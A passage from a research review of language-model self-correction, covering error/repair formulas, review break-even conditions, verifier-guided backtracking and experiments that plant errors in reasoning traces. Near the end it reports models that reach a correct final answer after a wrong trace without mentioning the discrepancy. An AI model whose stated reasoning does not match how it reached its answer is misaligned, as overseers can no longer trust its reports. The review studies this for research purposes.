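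Suppose that 10% of problems trigger a systematic error at the start that the model never repairs. On the other 90%, the model has an error rate of e = 1% and a repair rate of r = 20%, with no false alarms. Overall, it is on track 90% × 95%, or about 86%, of the time. Even if it repaired every slip perfectly, it would be on track at most 90% of the time, however long it reasoned.

An average repair rate would hide this ceiling. The average over all the problems is 18%, from which the formula predicts that the model will be on track 95% of the time, nine points too high. Evidence from programming suggests that problems differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly revising their own code in response to feedback, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

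Long reasoning could exceed the ceiling even with a very low repair rate, provided the rate is above zero and the escape from the wrong pattern lasts. If the model has a 0.1% chance per step of escaping, it will have escaped at least once in about 18% of cases after 200 steps and in over 99% after 5,000. But if the same words return the model to the pattern with probability 1% per step, the long-run chance of being outside it is only 9%. So a model needs a way to retain the correction, for instance by writing down that the question mentions no wolf and relying on that statement afterwards.

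### Reviewing a finished answer

A similar calculation applies when a model reviews a whole answer instead of correcting itself midway. Let *a* be its accuracy before the review, *k* the share of right answers it keeps and *c* the share of wrong answers it fixes. The new accuracy is

a′ = ak + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is a = 80%, and its review keeps k = 95% of the right answers and corrects c = 20% of the wrong ones. Changing right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and correcting wrong answers raises it by 4 points. Accuracy stays at 80%, even though 8% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. A researcher who looked only at total accuracy might conclude that the review had done nothing.

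The same review helps a weaker model and harms a stronger one:

| Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review with k = 95%, c = 20% | Share of right answers the model must keep to break even with c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 86.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 98.9% |

A stronger model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses this as a condition. Review improves accuracy only if

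c > (1 − k) · a / (1 − a)

The multiplier a / (1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore cannot gain from a review that makes more than one in 19 of its right answers wrong, even if the review fixes every wrong one. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) independently reached the same threshold and recommends repeating a review only when a model passes that threshold.

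Asking a strong model to revise its answers by default can lower its accuracy, which is an argument for careful review instead. The model could change an answer only when it finds a specific contradiction. This should raise *k*, the share of right answers it keeps, but somewhat lower *c*, the share of wrong answers it corrects. If the model starts at 95% accuracy, fixing 10% of wrong answers and spoiling 0.2% of right ones raises accuracy by 0.31 percentage points, while fixing 40% and spoiling 3% lowers it by 0.85 points.

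### How far repeated review can go

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens when a model reviews its answer again and again. They call *k* the confidence level and *c* the critique score. If both stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches the limit

c / (1 − k + c)

This is the two-state formula again, with 1 − k as the rate of going off track and c as the rate of returning. For k = 95% and c = 20% the limit is 80%, which explains why a model with 80% accuracy broke even. The distance from the limit is multiplied by k − c, here 0.75, in each round. A model that starts at 60% would reach 65% after one round and about 75% after five, while one that starts at 95% would decline towards 80%.

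Yang and colleagues draw three consequences from the theory:

- The final accuracy depends on *k* and *c* and not on the accuracy at the start.
- Accuracy settles faster when the difference between *k* and *c* is smaller.
- If an infallible verifier protects every right answer, so that k = 100%, accuracy approaches 100%.

The researchers tested the theory on selected combinations of eight models and eight sets of questions, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each combination, they estimated *k* and *c* from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over the next few. Over five rounds, accuracy followed the predicted curves closely and never rose above the limit. The theory also covered a case where accuracy fell from round to round towards a lower limit, which happened when the researchers asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about mathematics problems.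 The wording of the prompt had changed the rates and therefore the limit.

The good fit is partly due to the experiment's design. In each round, the language model saw only its latest answer, so it is reasonable to assume that the rates for a given question do not change between rounds. The assumption is less safe for a whole set of questions, because the easily fixed errors may disappear first and leave the harder ones. Yang and colleagues found the overall rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but five rounds might be too few to show a slow decline.

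Their theory for individual questions handles systematic errors better than their version for whole datasets, because it gives each question its own chance of repair and so its own limit. If that chance is zero for 10% of the questions and the model starts with all of those wrong, even an infallible verifier cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because the model will never offer the right answers for it to accept. Accuracy can approach 100%, as they predict, only if every wrong answer has some chance of repair.

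Yang and colleagues show that more rounds of the same review soon stop helping. Their claim that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning correction without outside feedback, goes further than their evidence. The limit applies to particular values of *k* and *c*, and training could change both. They tested models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B by asking the question again, and acknowledge that they do not know how accuracy changes within a long reasoning trace.

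### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, shows that an infallible verifier can limit how far errors accumulate by checking and correcting the text at intervals. Real verifiers make mistakes, however, and these can accumulate too.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that score unfinished answers. Ideally, the score of a partial answer would equal the average reward the model would earn by completing it. Software could then choose each next token with probability proportional to the model's probability for that token multiplied by the score of the resulting text. If the scores are exact and the reward is pass-or-fail, this method produces only passing answers, in the same relative proportions as the model would have produced them.

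Small errors in the verifier's scores can ruin the method over a long text. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string passes if it contains no c. The verifier recognises every c but overrates partial strings ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the method chooses a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 238 more a's than expected, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. Every string still passes, but the strings almost never resemble those the method would produce with accurate scores.

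In another example, the verifier is one step late. Its score shows whether the previous token was good but doesn't help in choosing the current one. Software can use this information only if it can go back and replace the previous token.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, VGB, that can delete tokens. It takes a random walk through partial texts. At each step, it stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons, and otherwise adds a token or removes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for it times the verifier's score for the longer text. The weight for removing the last token is the verifier's score for the current text. If all the continuations score poorly compared with the current text, the walk will probably go back when it moves.

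The proof uses the fact that, in the long run, how often this walk visits one finished answer relative to another depends only on the model's probabilities for those answers and their final rewards. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes, but they do not bias the finished answers. The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of its true value. Under these assumptions, the algorithm can come as close as desired to the right distribution of answers, and small scoring errors no longer compound with length.

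However, the walk can be slow. The bound on its number of steps grows with the square of the answer's length and the fourth power of the verifier's error factor, so scores that are wrong by up to a factor of ten could require 10,000 times as many steps as exact ones. The walk may also stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the growth in total steps to roughly the cube of the length, though Rohatgi and colleagues note that a refinement brings it back to the square.

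They also prove a weaker result that does not require an exact final reward or a limit on every error. The verifier's scores need only be accurate on average over the partial versions of good answers. The walk then gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, though not in their exact proportions. But they show that average accuracy over the model's usual output is not enough for any efficient algorithm. This matters for systematic errors, where the model rarely writes the right answer. A verifier could score nearly all of the model's typical attempts correctly and still reject the unusual opening that leads to the solution.

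Experiments with trained verifiers supported the theory on small tasks. When a language model completed sequences of balanced brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than most settings of the standard methods. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the intended range of lengths better than the forward-only method. VGB generally needed more computation to achieve these gains.

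Unlike a reasoning model that writes "wait", VGB removes the bad tokens, so the model continues as if it had never written them. In a reasoning trace, the mistake stays in the context, where it may influence what follows, as it did for the ordinary models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The theorem therefore supports backtracking by software around a model more directly than backtracking within a trace.

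### What imitation-learning theory says about drift

Robotics researchers have long shared Razied's worry about drift. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The recordings cover only situations the expert reached, so once the program makes a mistake, it may enter situations that the recordings don't cover and make further mistakes there.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a program that imitates an expert errs with probability *e* in the expert's situations, it may make as many as n²e mistakes over *n* steps. This is roughly because the program has *n* chances to leave the expert's path, and each departure can cause mistakes on up to *n* steps. For n = 200 and e = 0.1%, the bound allows 40 mistakes, whereas independent errors would produce an average of 0.2. Some problems do show this quadratic growth.

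The limit on the total extra cost is lower if mistakes can be repaired quickly. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) suppose that one wrong action adds a cost of at most *u* if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the program errs with probability *e* in the situations that it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most u × n × e. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, that is 1 instead of 40. The program must also learn how to recover as the expert would. Their method, DAgger, lets the program act, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do there and adds the answers to the training data. After several rounds, the data include the program's own mistakes and the right responses to them. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and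 playing Super Mario Bros.

The comparison suggests that a language model needs practice in recovering from its own (on-policy) errors, which ordinary next-token training on human text rarely provides. Razied thought that a large enough set of model mistakes with human corrections would have to be many times larger than the internet. The post's author agreed that even the small deviations looked dauntingly numerous, but suggested that a model might not need such a set. The author's reasoning, described as speculative, was that human language is rich enough to describe thought itself, so a model that imitates it might pick up the patterns of human thinking from a relatively modest amount of text.

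Later theory weakens the case that pure imitation must fail. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner can avoid quadratic growth in error without consulting the expert if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving high probability to the expert's actual choice. The result for linear growth assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Language models do train with this loss and share parameters across steps, but human writers vary their choices. For such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless the task meets a condition on how recoverable mistakes are.

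Imitation theory also measures success by how closely a program matches the expert. If people answer a trick question with the famous solution, a program that copies them perfectly will repeat their mistake without drifting from their behavior. Practice in returning to the expert's path would not help, because the mistake is part of that path.

### Conditions for correction, and what the formulas assume

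The conditions for correcting slips are demanding but achievable. A model must repair errors much faster than it creates them, its false alarms must become rarer as its accuracy rises, and it needs experience of the situations its own mistakes lead to. To correct systematic errors, the model must also have some chance of finding the right answer to that particular problem, and its check must not favour the wrong one. An outside verifier can supply the check, but it cannot make the model produce an answer that the model would never write. Majumdar proves that no amount of processing can recover information that the input leaves undetermined, although looking up a document can supply it.

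The formulas treat the repair rate *r* as constant, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is. An arithmetic slip may become easier to notice when it leads to an impossible result, such as a negative number of apples, in which case *r* rises with the age of the error. Alternatively, *r* may fall as later steps build on the slip until the whole solution looks consistent. The two-state calculation ignores the age of the error because it records only whether the chain is on track now.

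Reitich tested a similar simplification on arithmetic problems and small systems of equations. One model answered each problem, answered again after seeing another model's solution, and passed the result to a third model for checking. Reitich measured the two transitions separately and multiplied them to predict the combined effect. Within each of three samples, the predicted probabilities were off by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average, but one prediction for one group of problems was off by 13 points. Whether an answer was currently right was therefore a useful but incomplete summary of its history.

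The rates also depend heavily on the setup. When Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a worked solution from a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems, Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and spoiled 10. These are not cases of self-correction, but they show why a repair rate measured with one prompt, model or set of problems may not apply to another. Above all, the formulas do not give the value of *r* for an error that comes from a learned pattern. Longer reasoning might help if that value is small, but not if it is zero.

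## Tests that ask a model to review its own answer

A direct way to test self-correction is to let a model finish an answer, tell it to check its work, and see what it changes. Much of the case against self-correction comes from such tests, though many of them used models that are now old.

### Why the early gains disappeared

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted each model to answer a question, then to review its answer and report any problems, and then to answer the question again with the review available. They followed this with a second round of review. In a separate run, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right, as some earlier studies had done.

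| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key prevented correct answers from being flagged as wrong, so accuracy could only rise. On multiple-choice questions, it also revealed which of the options already tried were wrong. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the untried ones would fix half of its errors in two rounds, on average. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to its actual score, and GPT-4 to 91%, well above its actual score.

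Without the answer key, the models could not reliably judge their own answers. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers, and when it did change one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier studies had overstated the benefits of self-correction. Some had compared review with a single answer, although review uses more computation. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's mathematics, they scored 83.0% with nine responses, but a vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Another study, which used a writing task, had put helpful instructions only in the review prompt. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

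### The wording of the request

Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the earlier failures on such wording and on randomness in the models' output. They used neutral prompts and set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 scored 75.92% before reviewing its answers. After review, it scored 66.34% with the wording from Huang and colleagues and 76.00% with neutral wording.

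That last gain is about one question in 1,200. Averaged over six sets of questions, the four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. Neutral wording therefore prevented large losses in accuracy but produced only small gains. Zero temperature is not enough either, because Huang and colleagues had already used it with Llama 2, whose accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to 36.5% after two reviews. Liu and colleagues found one large gain, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, whose accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.5% to 88.6%. But the 3-billion-parameter version had started at 85.2%, so something other than weak reasoning had probably lowered the larger model's initial score.

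In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 11 models review their initial answers to yes-or-no reading questions, testing five review instructions on the same answers. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

Models also differ greatly in how they react to a bare "Are you sure?" In *Certainty robustness*, a 2026 test with 200 questions, one model went from 169 right answers to 174, while another fell from 133 to 67. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges turn right answers into wrong ones, and that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrects wrong ones. These challenges mostly measure how likely a model is to keep its answer.

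### Finding the fault and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of task. People marked the first mistake in each trace for four of the tasks, agreeing almost perfectly with one another, and a program marked it for the fifth. Models from OpenAI's GPT series then had to find the same mistakes. Tyen (2024) reports in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that the best of them was right only 52.9% of the time.

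To test whether the model could repair a mistake, the researchers supplied the mistake's location. Software kept the text before the mistake, generated eight new versions of the faulty step, picked one that differed from the original and let the model finish from there. This fixed more answers than it spoiled, and it worked better than restarting from a random step. But the model had a lot of help, because it didn't have to detect that an error existed, and the software prevented it from writing the same step again, which a model with a systematic error would tend to do.

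*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to identify the first wrong step in a student's work, even when given the correct solution.

A model may be unable to fix a wrong answer even when told that it is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a test in which five models were told only whether each answer to a four-option question was right. Choosing at random among the other three options would fix 33.3% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, a Claude model 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but a Mistral and a Llama model fixed only about 17%. A rate so far below chance suggests that these two models kept choosing particular wrong options, as they would if they had learned a wrong pattern. All five kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, and much of the gain in accuracy came from not mistaking right answers for wrong ones.

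### Writing separate thoughts

An ordinary reasoning trace has no clear boundaries between steps, which may be one reason models are bad at locating errors. Samanta and colleagues therefore had models write one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a judge rejected the final answer, the model identified the first incorrect thought. Software then deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from what remained.

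In one example, a Qwen model had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It chose a wrong method in its third thought and began to apply it in the fourth. After the answer turned out to be wrong, the model identified the fourth thought as the error, so the wrong method stayed in the text and led to another wrong answer. The model then identified the third thought as the error, switched to a suitable formula and got the right answer, 7. The correction method can therefore undo a bad choice of approach as well as a calculation error, provided the model goes back far enough.

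With separate thoughts, 36% to 90% of restarts began from error-free text, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% with ordinary traces. A restart from error-free text was on average 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one from text containing an error. Three Claude models judged by consensus where each error began, so these numbers are better for comparing the two formats than for measuring either precisely.

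Samanta and colleagues have published two estimates of how much the method helps when an outside judge has the right answers. The version from February 2026 reports a gain of 20 to 40 percentage points, and the revision from December reports 15 to 31. Different baselines probably explain much of the difference. The earlier version compares the final result with an ordinary reasoning trace, so its gain may include improvement from writing separate thoughts, before any correction. The revision starts every method from the same first answer, which makes its lower range the better estimate of correction itself. The revision also changed some prompts and the grading, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

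Even the lower range depends on a judge that would be unavailable in practice, and a model with such a judge can raise its score by guessing. In the February results, the smallest Llama model rose from 20% to 63% on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 7% to 12% on AIME competition problems, where a guess is rarely right. Guessing can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 24% to 70% on the AIME problems.

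When the models judged their own answers, the method corrected 10.8% of the wrong ones and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. A review with those average rates improves accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of a model's first answers are right, by the break-even formula in the previous section. The models flagged about three quarters of the wrong answers and left about three quarters of the right ones alone, but in later rounds they increasingly failed to recognise right answers. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at locating errors but not consistently better at judging whether an answer was right.

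Passing the model's criticism to the next attempt nearly doubled the gain for the GPT-OSS models, but smaller models struggled to use it. When Li gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku a similar hint, the error location that each model had itself identified, they fixed only about half as many errors as without it. Li left the whole faulty solution visible to the model, whereas the method with separate thoughts removes the part that the model has rejected.

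### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li's main result is that the strongest of three models was the worst at fixing its own errors. Each model attempted the same 500 school mathematics problems and then reviewed its incorrect solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Share fixed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% | 22–37% |
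| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% | 20–34% |

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, fixed its errors about 1.6 times as often as DeepSeek-Chat. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were mistakes in calculation, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. If this held generally, review would become less useful as models improved, because most remaining errors would be systematic.

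The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. If DeepSeek had fixed three more errors, it would have matched GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku fixed the largest share of its errors, although only 37% of them were in calculation. A model that misunderstands its error may also misclassify it. And even if the pattern is real, the problems a strong model gets wrong may just be harder.

Newer models give a mixed picture. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers to several kinds of problem. One was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Others came from a difficult collection of reasoning tasks. Their counts give the following shares of wrong answers that each model fixed:

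| Model | Logical formulas | Reasoning, open answer | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 9% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was by far the most accurate of the five models on the reasoning tasks. It fixed the smallest share of its errors on questions with open answers, nearly the largest share on multiple-choice questions, and all of its few errors on the formulas. The kind of task affected the share of errors fixed more than the strength of the model did.

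Review worked best where a model could check an answer against explicit conditions. On the formulas, accuracy rose for all five models, from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with very few false alarms. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more correct answers wrong than it fixed. These results contradict the general claim that models cannot correct themselves without feedback. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a vote among fresh attempts, so the results do not show that review is better.

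### When no clear signal marks an error

Many real tasks have no single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test, each with one right answer and a tempting wrong one. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten. The models were not allowed to copy questions from the published test.

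A panel of three models judged whether each question was valid. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but questions already judged valid stayed in the count, so the share could not have fallen. A plain instruction to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did better on average, but for six of the eight models the difference could have been due to chance. Models marketed as reasoning models did no better than the others.

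When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected from how common each type of failure was overall. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number. Its reasoning described the riddle as widely shared but not part of the test, which was false. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and chose the same riddle. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the information it needed but did not use it.

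This is close to a direct observation of a systematic error remaining after review, even though the model had an outside signal that something was wrong. But the study covers one unusual task and models from 2025, and the judges agreed only moderately with human raters about which questions were valid.

### Review comes after the reasoning

A reasoning model can usually check its work before it answers, so a later review covers only the errors it didn't fix the first time. Suppose a model goes wrong on 40 of 100 problems, corrects 30 of them while reasoning, and fixes one more when told to review. Its repair rate on a review test would be 1 in 10, although it had repaired 31 of 40 errors overall. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gains of their strongest model. A model can therefore have a low repair rate in review and still correct itself well while reasoning.

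Review tests can also overstate a model's ability. They prompt the model to look for errors, while a model in the middle of its reasoning has to decide for itself when to look. A second pass may also help only because it gives the model time to finish its reasoning. When Zhang tested the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 mathematics problems, 650 of its first traces reached the length limit before they were complete.

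*AhaPro* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether models revise their answers, by comparing the answer a model first preferred with its final one. The problems are Chinese picture puzzles that stand for phrases. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 and had no net gain once the benchmark excluded a correction between two nearly identical phrases. Current models can therefore improve on their first answers, but these two differed greatly in how often they did. The counts don't show whether the 23 errors Qwen corrected were occasional slips or errors it would have made on every try.

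## Tests that alter the reasoning midway

Experimenters study how a model handles errors partway through an answer by letting it write part of a solution, changing something in it, and having the model continue as if it had written the altered text itself. They can then compare the result with what the model does without the change. Most companies don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply, so these tests mainly use models whose weights are public.

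*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B solves a word problem. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. She worked 45 hours, so she earned $400 + 5 × $12 = $460. Llama wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model changed the overtime factor in that text to 1.5, which makes the overtime rate $15 and would lead to an answer of $475. When Llama continued the solution, it wrote that the factor in the problem was 1.2, recalculated the rate as $12 and carried on from there.

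Llama detected, located and repaired the error without being prompted to look for errors. This error was easier to catch because the planted number contradicted a number in the question.

### The same error as the user's or the model's own

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may have that ability but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by showing models the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the test puts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's error but ended its reply after the inserted one without correcting it.

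The full test had 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors, and 448 harder solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured the gap between the two positions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, while reasoning models had little or none.

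Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It brought ordinary models close to the reasoning models built from them, as these accuracies after the model's "own" error show:

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Ordinary with "Wait" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
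| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off and on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding one word gives a model no new knowledge of mathematics, so the ordinary models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to training data. In five common collections of training replies, the typical reply contains no "wait", "however" or similar word. The typical trace contains 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning-model traces and 170 in another. Training one model on about 5,300 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

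Tsui acknowledges that the test cannot separate who made the error from where it appears in the conversation. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to write something in reply, but after its own answer it can simply stop. "Wait" also makes stopping less natural, which may account for part of its effect.

A larger gap is that Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the test could not count how often the word makes a model abandon correct reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, ran a similar test after both wrong and right statements, using models that answer questions about images. Accuracy fell sharply when they began the model's reasoning with a statement pointing to a wrong answer, and adding "but I think" recovered part of the loss. When the statement pointed to the right answer, the same words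 lowered accuracy. Such phrases seem to push the model away from whatever came before, right or wrong, so they are most useful when an experimenter who knows the answer decides where to put them.

### Recovery without reasoning training

Silver and colleagues tested whether models recover without any such marker. They planted errors in the first 100 tokens of each solution and measured how often the final answer was right. Six of their seven models scored as follows:

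| Model | School mathematics, undisturbed | School mathematics, after a planted error | Competition mathematics, undisturbed | Competition mathematics, after a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
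| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, but Llama and Qwen 2.5 still recovered in roughly two out of five school mathematics problems and came fairly close to QwQ in competition mathematics. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have, which fits Tsui's result. The small models mostly followed the error, although they could solve the problems when their reasoning was not altered.

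QwQ's recovery also depended on which model had written the beginning of the solution. When it continued a solution that a different model had begun, its accuracy in school mathematics was only 24%, compared with 87% for R1. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to start its usual self-questioning after text in an unfamiliar style, so its checking was partly a stylistic habit that depended on context.

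### Bypass, correction and propagation

A right answer after a planted error does not prove that the model corrected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In a bypass, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. In a self-correction, it points out the error and fixes it. In propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

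They used questions that Gemma 2 9B had already answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step near the beginning, middle or end of the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation. Others inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The 21,238 continuations divided like this:

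| Questions | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the error. The kind of error mattered much less. In school mathematics, false claims led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time and altered numbers 3.9% of the time, but in difficult multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time. Making the altered number more or less absurd changed little. Errors planted early propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for late ones.

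Jia and Mu take this to mean that models rely little on their traces for easy questions but do rely on them for hard ones. If so, errors in a trace are most likely to mislead a model on the problems where it most needs the trace. Reasoning training seems to reduce this risk. A small model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's traces) followed the error in 17% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model.

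Bypass and self-correction are hard to tell apart. Another language model classified the continuations, and among those that avoided propagation, the share it labelled bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 classified many of the supposed corrections as bypass, so open correction was probably rarer than the table suggests. They also found that the scoring had missed some right answers in hard reasoning. In a random sample, they found propagation in 24% of hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. This was still higher than the 15% they found for general knowledge and the 0% for school mathematics.

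On the same collection of school problems, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer after 96% of Jia and Mu's planted errors, while the larger Gemma 2 27B did so after only 12% of those from Silver and colleagues. Jia and Mu tested only questions the model had already solved, but this explains little of the gap, because the larger model solves 91% of the problems when no error is planted. The two teams probably planted errors in ways that differ in some important respect, such as how well the error fits the surrounding text. Until that difference is known, neither number can be treated as a model's general rate of recovery.

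### Right answers after wrong traces

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the reasoning trace and the final answer separately. In one example, they inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into the trace of a model distilled from R1. The model carried the error through the rest of the trace and concluded $20. After the trace ended, it gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the difference.

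Three such distilled models usually recovered silently. In school mathematics, the trace ended wrong but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases, and the models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 43% of the errors within the trace in school mathematics and 82% in competition mathematics, and recovered silently from another 20% and 11%. Counting only open corrections would therefore greatly underestimate recovery in some models but not in others.

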